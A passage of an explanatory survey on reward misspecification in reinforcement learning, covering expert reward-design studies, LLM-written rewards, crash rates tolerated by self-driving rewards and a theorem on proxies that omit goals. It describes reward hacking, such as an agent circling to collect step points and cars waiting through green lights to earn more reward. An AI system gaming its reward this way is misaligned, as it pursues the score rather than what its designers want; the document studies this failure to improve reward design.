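points a step. This is 1.05 at five steps and 0.98 at six, so the better policy switches to never eating between those distances. The exact point depends on the timing convention. If thirst could also arrive on the step when the agent drinks, drinking forever would earn only 0.9 and the switch would come between seven and eight steps. The results for 3 and 8 steps are the same either way.

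A smaller bonus helps, but how small it must be depends on how far apart food and water are. If being free of thirst is worth x points and being free of hunger is worth 1, the eating policy is better only when x is below 10f / (11 − 10f). That limit is 1.96 at 3 steps, 0.54 at 9 and 0.20 at 16. Booth and colleagues used a small grid, with food and water 3 to 9 steps apart, and a large one, with them 5 to 16 steps apart. A designer who decided that hunger matters twice as much as thirst would set x to 0.5, and if they tested the reward only on the small grid, it would work. On the large grid, the same reward would sometimes produce an agent that never ate.

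The reward from the 2009 search does better because it slightly penalizes staying at the water. With food 9 steps away, the eating policy earns about 0.10 a step under that reward, while staying at the water earns −0.01.

### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues first studied a different problem, which they call reward overfitting. A reward is overfitted if it does better than some alternative in one learning setting but worse across a wider range of settings. A setting is a learning algorithm together with its adjustable values, such as the learning rate (how far each new experience changes the agent's estimates) and the discount factor (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay).

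They let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed the rewards that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward in each setting with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and added up the true score over all of training. Then they ranked the rewards and compared the rankings between settings. On the scale they used, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The results ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so how well a reward worked in one setting barely predicted how well it would work in another.

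For example, the reward [-1.0, -1.0, -1.0, 0.1] produced between about 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 when it was 0.8. However, changing the discount factor changes the total that the agent is trying to maximise, and so arguably changes the task. The comparison between two learning rates avoids this problem, and its correlation was still only 0.11.

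The researchers also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by participants in their study. Five of the six pairwise correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25. The most striking case was the reward [-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], which scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Part of that gap was luck, since the researchers had picked out the most extreme cases, but it remained large in 30 further trials, with averages of around 139,000 and 15,000.

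Some plain rewards transferred better to other training settings. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [-0.05, -0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which gives nothing for drinking. In retests at 0.8 and 0.5, it did at least as well as the rewards that had previously ranked first at those values, but it lost to another reward at the higher learning rate. All these totals cover the whole of training, so they favour rewards that help the agent learn quickly. A reward with a low total may still describe the task correctly.

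### Thirty experts and four numbers

For the human study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and train at least three agents. They could watch the agents and see graphs of the true score. Those whose agents finished in the top ten received a $10 bonus.

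The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy scored as well as the best policy for the true task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53 per cent, failed to encode the task, although participants knew their rewards had to work for every layout.

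The failures fit the worked example. One participant submitted [-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which is close to half of [0, 1, 1, 2], and halving every number doesn't change which policy is best. This reward worked for neighbouring corners, but for opposite corners the best policy was to stay hungry and free of thirst. Failures were also more common on the large grid (8 of 12 participants) than on the small one (8 of 18).

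The problem was easy to miss in testing. Four of the 12 possible placements of food and water put them in opposite corners, so someone who trained only three agents had about a 30 per cent chance of never seeing that layout.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68 per cent of experts overfitted their rewards. This was 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. The researchers counted a reward as overfitted if the same person had tried and rejected another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031. But with several rejected rewards and three algorithms, there are many chances for a rejected reward to come out ahead. When the researchers compared averages over all three algorithms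 instead, the figure was 11 of 24, or 46 per cent.

### Judging states one at a time

Participants spoke aloud as they worked, and the researchers looked for patterns in what they said. Most (83 per cent) chose reward values by judging how good each state was. One said that it was best to be free of both needs, worst to have both, and better to be free of thirst than of hunger. The best policy under the resulting reward, [-1.0, 0.3, -0.35, 1.0], was to drink forever.

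The algorithm instead adds the numbers up over time, so a mediocre state that the agent can stay in may be worth more than a very good one that it has to travel to. Under this participant's reward, the agent earns 0.3 for every step it stays at the water and loses a full point for each step of the walk back from the food. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned this accumulation, and noticing it did not always prevent the mistake. The participant who submitted [-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] had warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet the submitted reward gave 0.5 for that state.

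Booth and colleagues conclude that this way of thinking was the main cause of the invalid rewards. The transcripts make that plausible, but the study had no comparison group taught to think about total reward. Judging states separately also doesn't always lead to failure. About 25 participants did it and 14 rewards passed, so at least nine of those participants must have written a valid reward. Some failures may also have come from the discount factor, because a low one gives little weight to food that is many steps away. Participants chose their own discount factors, and the researchers kept them when testing the rewards.

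Although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], 97 per cent of participants shaped their rewards. They were given the correct specification in words and could have copied it into the four boxes, but most tried to improve on it.

The study is good evidence that people who know the method can misstate a goal even when they have the complete rules, and that a reward can work in one layout and fail in another. However, a grid world with four reward values is not enough to estimate how often professional projects get their rewards wrong. The participants were mostly students with an hour to work, while professionals may have weeks, colleagues and better tests. But real tasks also have many more terms and seldom come with an exact score.

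The participants' way of working was typical. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners from companies and universities, 22 (92 per cent) had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward, and a review of published rewards for self-driving cars found the same practice. Seven of the practitioners had seen their agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it.

### Checking totals before training

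One remedy is a form of shaping that cannot change the best policy. Potential-based shaping, which dates from 1999, gives each state s a value Φ(s) and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is 1 when the agent is free of thirst and 0 otherwise, the agent gains about a point when it quenches its thirst and loses a point when thirst returns. Another drink in between earns nothing, and in fact costs slightly more than nothing because of the discount. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that over an unlimited run this shifts the totals of all behaviours that start from the same state by the same amount, so it leaves their order unchanged. The method protects a correct reward from a careless hint, but the designer still has to get the original reward right.

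The same researchers propose a score for how well a reward's totals match human judgement. A person who knows the task ranks some examples of behaviour, and a computer checks how often the totals put each pair in the same order. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, which ranks above staying parked, though most people would prefer the parked car. The other five pairs among these four behaviours are in the right order, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

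Eleven practitioners tested the score by choosing between pairs of rewards in the hungry-thirsty world. They chose the reward that trained the better agent in 65 per cent of cases without the score, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent when they also saw a chart of the rankings. But the rankings came from the task's true score, so they were free of the mistakes a human expert might make. The rankings would also need to include the right examples. Only a comparison between drinking forever and eating at a distant food source would expose the error in [0, 1, 1, 2].

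In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts when the designers had seen the score, and in 20 per cent when they had not. Only five people worked without the score, and their average and margin of error are consistent with one person succeeding every time and the other four never succeeding. The task was laborious in both groups, with an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without. The study assumed that the eight terms covered everything that mattered, so it did not test whether the score would help a designer notice a missing goal.

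### Rewards written by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write rewards as code. Two early systems were Text2Reward, which revised its code in response to human comments, and Eureka, which trained agents on many candidate rewards and used the results to write new ones. Later systems improved the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the attempts in a tree and outperformed earlier systems of this kind on 17 simulated control tasks, and *R^2E* (2026) keeps a pool of the best rewards found so far, which several specialised roles build on. These systems still rely on trial and error, though they do it faster than a human designer. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that a language model may reward something irrelevant, such as how fast a robot lifts a pot.

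*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how such rewards go wrong. In one of the paper's grid worlds, where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated the drink-forever mistake. It wrote a reward that gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so fifty steps earned a whole point. The agent learned to walk in circles collecting these points and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time.

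Across ten runs on this task, agents succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time with no shaping and 58.3 per cent with a reward that the model wrote in one attempt. When the researchers trained a trial agent, diagnosed the fault and had the model revise its reward up to three times, success rose to 97.6 per cent. With rewards written by people, it reached 100 per cent. On a task that looked easier, crossing a gap in a strip of lava, the model's rewards lowered success from 64.4 per cent without shaping to 38.2 per cent with the first reward and 54.4 per cent after revision.

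Much of the gain seems to have come from telling the model which mistakes to avoid. Given only the trial results and a request to improve the reward, the model achieved 68.6 per cent success on the key-and-door task. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised this to 87.6 per cent, and the full diagnosis raised it to 97.6 per cent, although with ten runs each, both increases could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also compared Haiku with two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, after giving all three complete documentation and the list of mistakes from the start. Revision produced no statistically reliable improvement in any of the six comparisons. Errors in using the software disappeared with the fuller instructions, so some of the earlier failures were due to incomplete instructions.

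The diagnosis of reward hacking can also be wrong. The researchers treated a high reward combined with a low success rate as a warning sign. In a small test on a second task, switching this warning off raised success from 71 to 100 per cent, apparently because the warning had led the model to rewrite rewards that were working.

All of this requires a reliable measure of success. Grid worlds have one, but for many tasks writing the measure is as hard as writing the reward. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to do without such a measure in a realistic racing game. One language model wrote the rewards, and a second model watched videos of the trained agents and chose the best. A person then commented on the chosen agent before the next round. The system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward that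 experts had refined over a long time. The researchers tested the system with one car on one track, and a member of their team provided the comments. The researchers also point out that a user's first description is often imperfect and that people refine what they want by watching what the agent does.

Automated design can therefore make reward errors rarer where someone can recognise success, but it does not remove them. If the judge sees only races on one track, or only layouts with the water close to the food, a reward that fails elsewhere will still look correct. More elaborate rewards also bring new risks. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes that an agent may learn to exploit any shaping term added to the reward.

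## Reward functions for self-driving cars and the crash rates they accept

A self-driving car has to reach its destination, avoid collisions, keep its passengers comfortable and obey the law. Researchers who train driving agents by reinforcement learning usually combine these goals in a weighted sum. The weights determine how much crash risk is acceptable to complete a trip, even if no designer chose that figure. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) calculated the acceptable risk for published reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. For every function they could test, the acceptable crash rate was higher than their estimate for a drunk teenage driver.

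### How weights become priorities

One of these rewards comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It has five terms:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are changes in how much of the car is over the pavement or the oncoming lane. The weights subtract only 0.00002 points for a crash that wrecks the car, as much as the car earns for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The main deterrent is that a crash ends the trip, so the car can't earn points for the rest of the route. On a one-kilometre route worth about 1,000 points, a crash ten metres from the destination loses only about ten.

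The effect of a penalty also depends on how often it applies. A reward function from 2018 subtracted 100 points once for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, but 100 points every tenth of a second for overlapping the oncoming lane. One second of overlap therefore carried ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian, although a collision also ended the trip, so the car could earn no more points for speed.

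Some goals are hard to score even before anyone weights them against other goals. If a car earns points in proportion to the distance covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores as much for progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi. Breaking the law is also hard to score because it can lead to fines, time in court or prison, which have no common unit.

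### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications, including all the work on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten closely, and wrote to the researchers for details that the papers left out. They applied eight checks:

| Problem | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping: rewarding habits as well as outcomes | 13 of 19 publications rewarded habits such as staying in lane |
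| Wrong order: a clearly worse trip gets a higher total | 7 of 9 rewards gave a crash a higher total than staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes | No blatant ones, but a racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Missing goals | All 10 rewards lacked at least one |
| Redundant goals: two terms count the same outcome | No count |
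| Trial-and-error design | All 8 teams that described their process had used it |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers left out details |

They treat the last three problems as warnings and the others as definite faults. Some counts depend on judgement, since few papers said which terms described the real goal and which were hints. The tests of crash rates are more objective because they require only arithmetic and some assumptions about speed and distance.

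### A crash or a parked car

To check how reward functions rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The table gives the total reward for each car under five of the nine reward functions they could test.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
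|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA paper (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, another reward (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Turning at a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The town and roundabout reward functions give points for every moment of good driving, so a car that crashes halfway through its trip gains far more points than it loses in the crash. On the roundabout, a collision loses 10 points, and a car driving at the best speed gains almost all of them back in a fifth of a second. Only the junction and crowd reward functions score a parked car higher than one that crashes halfway. One of the seven reward functions that failed this comparison was for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply.

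### The indifference-point test

A reward can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still tolerate a high risk of crashing. To measure this, Knox and colleagues find the crash probability at which driving and staying parked have the same average total. If a completed trip scores S, a crash C and staying parked P, that probability is

q = (S − P) / (S − C)

Suppose a completed trip scores 10, a crash −100 and staying parked 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same average score when the crash rate q is 10/110, or one trip in eleven, because ten completed trips earn 100 points and one crash loses 100. Driving has the higher average only if the car crashes less often than this.

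To convert the result into distance, they count the completed trips per crash and add half a trip for the one that ended early. In the example, that makes 10.5 trips, or 105 km per crash if each trip is 10 km long.

For the junction reward, q is 1.8/10.9, which is a crash on about one trip in six. The trips are about 20 metres long, so this is one crash every 0.11 km. The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, with a crash on about one 40-metre trip in 26, or one every 1.02 km. The 1.02 km result follows from the crash total of about −2,342 that the reward's formula gives, not the −515.71 printed in the paper.

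Human drivers do much better. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) reports 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers aged 16 and 17, or one every 112,000 km. Drivers in their fifties had one every 511,000 km. Knox and colleagues assumed that being drunk multiplies the risk by 37, so a drunk teenager would crash about every 3,000 km. They say the crowd reward tolerates a crash rate 2,000 times the drunk teenager's, though the ratio from these figures is closer to 3,000.

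The comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor crashes, and the car in the crowd moves at about walking pace through a single junction or bend. But no plausible correction would account for a difference this large, and a crash on one trip in 26 is unacceptable however short the trip is.

These figures do not predict how often a trained car will crash, because an agent that can drive more safely still scores higher by doing so. The weights matter most when driving more safely loses points elsewhere. In the example, a crash leaves the car 110 points worse off than a completed trip, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 1.1 points. If slowing down would achieve this but lose 2 points for lateness, the agent scores higher by keeping its speed. For the indifference point to match the crash rate of drivers in their fifties, the penalty on 10-km trips would have to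 be about 511,000 points instead of 100.

Goals that look unrelated to crashes also move the indifference point. The junction reward subtracts 0.01 points every fifth of a second, so a parked car loses 1 point by the 20-second time limit. The same researchers allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view. A parked car would then lose 3 points, and if the other totals stayed the same, the indifference point would rise to a crash on about one trip in three without any change to the collision penalty.

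One practical argument for a low crash penalty is that a beginner crashes often, so under a large penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from an agent that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves. A penalty that suits a beginner is too low for a good driver, so leaving it unchanged makes the reward function understate how much crashes matter.

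### When a rewarded habit makes driving less safe

The 13 publications that rewarded habits encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane, steer straight, overtake or keep away from other vehicles. One penalised having the turn signal on. Such habits often go with good driving but are proxies for it, and Knox and colleagues advise designers to reward outcomes instead.

Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Suppose the reward in the worked example also subtracts 1 point for each lane change. Staying in lane carries a 0.8 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian, and moving over reduces it to 0.1 per cent. The lower risk raises the expected reward by 0.007 × 110 = 0.77 points, which is less than the 1-point penalty, so the agent stays in its lane. The publication they cite for this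 penalty used a simulation in which collisions apparently could not happen, so its tests could not have exposed the problem.

Goals that people really have can also conflict with safety. Rewarding a car for saving fuel discourages it from accelerating, even to escape danger. But fuel costs money, and with the right weight, saving it would almost never outweigh avoiding a collision. A penalty for lane changes has no correct weight, because nobody wants fewer lane changes for their own sake.

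### Missing and redundant goals

If a reward covers progress but not comfort, the car can accelerate and brake sharply without penalty. Knox and colleagues checked the ten rewards against a list that included progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car. Every reward lacked something on the list, although they call this check highly subjective.

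Redundancy, the opposite error, counts one outcome twice. For instance, a reward might penalise both collisions and repair bills. Hitting a wall then incurs both penalties in full, while hitting a pedestrian may do little damage to the car. With 100 points for any collision and up to 50 for repairs, the penalty could be 150 points for the wall and not much more than 100 for the pedestrian. A repair term added to make the car more careful would then favour hitting the pedestrian. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to objects and repairs, and counting each once.

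They also suggest expressing every term in money, which would make the weights easier to examine. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death would be worth $11.60, but comfort and fear are harder to price.

### Strict priorities and separate scores

A designer can rank goals instead of adding them together. Under a strict priority order, the agent compares its options on the most important goal and considers the next goal only to break a tie. No amount of speed can then make up for a higher risk of collision. However, two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the lower goals may never affect the choice. Parking is safer than any trip, so the car would stay parked. The designer can treat all risks below some threshold as equal, but then has to decide how much risk is acceptable,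 a decision that was implicit in the weights when the goals were added together.

Some designers try to make one goal take priority over the others by attaching a very large penalty to failing it. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a large collision penalty so that avoiding collisions outweighs every other goal. The agent then ranks a guaranteed crash last, but if it maximises average reward, it will still accept a small enough chance of one. If a completed trip earns 10 points, a crash loses M points and staying parked earns nothing, the agent will drive whenever the chance of a crash is below 10/(10 + M), which is above zero however large M is.

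*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) sets a penalty of 100 for deliberately driving through a pedestrian to reduce casualties elsewhere, and claims that no choice of weights could make the car do this. But the formula multiplies the penalty by its own weight, and a small enough weight would cancel the penalty's effect. Software can also weaken a large penalty through clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range, as Knox warns in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If that range is −1 to 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 is reduced to 1 and counts no more than a reward of 1 for arriving.

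Another option is to keep a separate score for each goal and train a set of policies that balance the goals differently. The owner can then switch policies when priorities change, for example when fuel becomes more expensive. But someone still has to choose a policy before the car sets off, and can make the same mistakes as a designer choosing weights. Training many policies may also require more data.

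### Is one number enough?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising a scalar reward, a single number at each step, could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. They pointed out that one number can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also argued that a general method for maximising one number would solve the special cases too, while a method built for several goals would not usually generalise.

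Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is just the special case of a list of rewards with one entry. They accept that one number may be enough for learning facts or imitating others. But they argue that animals have many drives that work on different timescales, such as pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait. They also argue that an agent with separate scores can adapt when its priorities change, while one that has seen only the total has no basis to adapt. They think relying on a single number makes unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely in very capable systems.

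They also make two mathematical objections. One is that a weighted sum can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose one driving style scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a balanced style scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced style always totals 4, while one of the extreme styles always totals at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced style.

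No single number can represent a strict priority order, such as one that ranks trips by crash risk and uses travel time only to break ties. Each level of risk would need its own interval on the number line, with room for all the travel times, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more possible levels of risk than fractions.

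The objection about compromises applies to weighted sums, but not to every single-number reward. For example, multiplying speed by comfort gives the balanced style 16 and the others 0. The objection about priority orders applies to any single-number reward, but it matters less for driving. The indifference-point test assumes that some crash risk is small enough to accept for the sake of a trip, and anyone who wants the car to drive at all agrees. The argument about changing priorities seems stronger, because fuel prices, laws and passengers' wishes change.

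### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Many recent reward functions are still sums of separate terms. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) adds terms for progress, safety, comfort, keeping to the path and obeying red lights, while *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) takes a weighted average of penalties. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still penalises distance from the centre of the lane. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for changing lanes and for entering the oncoming lane, as well as a bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would also earn.

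*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) still describes tuning the reward weights by trial and error over repeated training runs, with priority for safety. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) instead sets the weights from stated priorities, and gives two-thirds of the weight on its three continuous terms to keeping a safe distance.

Crash penalties can still be low. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these numbers alone, driving scores better than staying parked as long as the car hits a pedestrian on fewer than 62.5 per cent of trips. The paper is about controlling rare risks, so something other than the reward may also restrain the car.

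In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a loophole in Roach, a popular reward function that adds up several terms. Roach rewards the car for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Traffic lights in the CARLA simulator have long red phases and short green ones, so some cars learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward at the next red. Many eventually stopped doing this but still slowed down when approaching green lights.

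Their alternative rewards only the percentage of the route completed, and multiplies that progress by a factor below 1 while the car is speeding or breaking another minor rule. A collision ends the trip and also subtracts 1 point. The car gets no reward while waiting at a light, and the total for a route is at most 100 points. Which reward worked better depended on the batch size, the amount of experience used in each training update. With small batches, cars trained with Roach's reward scored 34 on a driving benchmark and those trained with the new reward scored 21. When the batches were four times as large, the scores were 2 with Roach's reward and 38 with the new one.

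The new reward would fail the parked-car test, since crashing halfway earns 49 points and staying parked earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that agents early in training would not lose points for starting to drive. Their final agent, trained on far more data, still had many fewer collisions than the Roach agent. A reward can therefore fail the test and produce a comparatively safe driver, at least while finishing the route is the best way to earn points.

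*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) also multiplies progress by quality factors, but it replaces the progress points for any 3.2-second stretch that includes a collision with a flat −5, which is always less than the car would get for standing still. However, if full progress earns 1 point per step, a clean stretch is worth up to 27.5 points. Over that stretch alone, driving at full speed has a higher expected reward than standing still unless the chance of a collision is above 85 per cent. The method adds other penalties during training that are not part of the reward.

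Some evidence also suggests that exact weights matter less than the choice of goals. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), changing the weights had only a minor effect on a planner's benchmark score, while removing whole terms, especially progress, lowered it noticeably. Pan and colleagues' simulations also supported this. But a benchmark score averages over many drives, so it may hardly change when the weights alter what a car does in a rare emergency.

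## A theorem on goals left out when resources are shared

Every driving reward that Knox and colleagues examined closely lacked at least one goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied how much harm such an omission can do when all the goals draw on the same limited resources. In their mathematical model, an agent that keeps advancing the goals it was given eventually takes as many resources as it can from the goals that were left out.

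### The model and its two main results

A person cares about L attributes of the world, such as income, health and free time. A state s = (s₁, …, s_L) gives the level of each attribute, and U(s) is the true value of that state to the person. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C(s) is the resources the state uses minus the resources available. Each attribute i also has a lowest possible level, bᵢ.

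The agent receives a proxy Ũ that covers only J of the L attributes. It changes the world gradually, pushing Ũ towards its highest possible value. Under the model's assumptions, U, Ũ and C are continuous, U and C increase with every attribute, and Ũ increases with every attribute it covers. These assumptions don't restrict how the agent learns or what route it takes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the state settles at some s*, then

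s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out.

To prove this, suppose a left-out attribute is still above its lowest level. The agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute on its list. This would increase the proxy, so the agent has not yet reached the highest possible score.

This may do little harm if the person can live with the lowest level. The second theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. The condition is that, for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning here that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. A large enough change in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

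If this condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any left-out attribute k and any u, however low, there is a threshold B such that the true value eventually falls to u or less whenever bₖ is below B. If the condition fails, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

The proof starts with the possible states worth at least u. By compactness, one of them has the highest proxy score. If attribute k can go low enough, the agent can beat that score by taking a little more from k. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u.

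### A worked example

Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, and their true value is

U = √x + √y

Because of the square roots, each extra unit adds less than the one before. The total x + y may not exceed 10, and neither attribute can go below 0. The state starts at (2, 2), so 6 units are unused. The table compares an agent whose only goal is x with an agent that has the complete goal.

| Resources in use | Goal is x only | True value | Complete goal | True value |
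|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (2, 2) | 2.83 | (2, 2) | 2.83 |
| 5 | (3, 2) | 3.15 | (2.5, 2.5) | 3.16 |
| 7 | (5, 2) | 3.65 | (3.5, 3.5) | 3.74 |
| 10 | (8, 2) | 4.24 | (5, 5) | 4.47 |
| 10, later | (9, 1) | 4.00 | (5, 5) | 4.47 |
| 10, at the end | (10, 0) | 3.16 | (5, 5) | 4.47 |

At first the agent with the incomplete goal raises x from unused resources and leaves y alone, so the true value rises from 2.83 to 4.24. After (8, 2), every further unit of x has to come from y. At that point, gaining x adds about 0.18 per unit, while losing y subtracts about 0.35. The decline speeds up because the last units of y are worth the most.

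Early success is weak evidence that the goals were specified correctly, because both agents succeed at first. After the first unit of extra resources, their results differ by only 0.5 per cent. Someone who measured only the total could test the agent many times in these conditions and see only improvement. A test with scarce resources would be more informative. If x + y could not exceed 5, the same agent would raise the value to 3.15 and then reduce it to 2.24, which is below the starting value.

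Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' attention and space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

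### What the theorem does not guarantee

In the worked example, the person ends up with 3.16, more than the 2.83 they started with, though they would have done better to stop the agent at (8, 2). Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a similar example to show that the theorem does not guarantee a loss compared with the starting point. The damage is limited because y cannot fall below its minimum.

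Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any measure of value with a lower bound, even though a proxy can do serious harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The worked example has a lower bound, since √x + √y is never below 0, so the second theorem does not apply to it. The first theorem still explains why y falls to 0.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some left-out attribute start above its lowest level and that every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level be worse than the starting state. If the condition holds, an agent that pursues the proxy far enough does net harm. In the worked example, the best state without any y is worth 3.16. A start at (2, 2) fails the condition, but a start at (3, 3), worth 3.46, meets it. So the same incomplete goal helps a person who starts with little but harms one who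 starts with more.

### Complementary attributes and other assumptions

The shape of the true value also matters. The next table keeps the same agent and resource limit but changes how the person values x and y.

| True value | At (2, 2) | At (8, 2) | As y reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y: each can replace the other | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| √x + √y: each has diminishing returns | 2.83 | 4.24 | 3.16 |
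| √(xy): each is useless without the other | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| min(x, y): only matched pairs count | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ln x + ln y: running out is disastrous | 1.39 | 2.77 | falls without limit |

If the attributes can fully replace each other, leaving one out loses no value. If they are complementary, like left and right shoes, the agent eventually destroys all the value, including that of the attribute it was asked to raise. With matched pairs, there is no gain even at first, which makes the error easier to notice. The logarithms in the last row produce the unlimited loss of the second theorem. Matching the model exactly would require treating ln x and ln y as the attributes, since they have no lower bound.

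Attributes can also be complementary because the agent needs one to produce the other. Suppose x can be at most three times y, as when a farm's output depends on the condition of its soil. The agent then has a reason to look after y even though y is not one of its goals. It stops at (7.5, 2.5), which is worth 4.32, and the true value never falls along the way. HAL's crew was protected in the same way as long as the mission depended on them. The theorem does not cover such dependencies, because it assumes that less of one attribute always makes room for more of another.

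In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer objected that the result depends heavily on this assumption. The same reviewer pointed out that the simplest way to guarantee compactness uses another strong assumption, that total value and total cost are sums with a separate term for each attribute, which rules out complementary attributes. However, the first theorem does not need this second assumption, so it still applies when a person values attributes that are complementary.

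Another reviewer objected to the whole set-up because it implies an agent that can take arbitrary actions, whereas engineers build and test systems for particular tasks. An agent with narrow abilities may be unable to affect the attributes its designers forgot. That protection weakens as designers give agents more tools and permissions.

### Limiting the agent's impact

One remedy is to make the agent keep every attribute that the proxy leaves out at its starting level. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value. In the worked example, the agent stops at (8, 2) and achieves 95 per cent of the best possible value.

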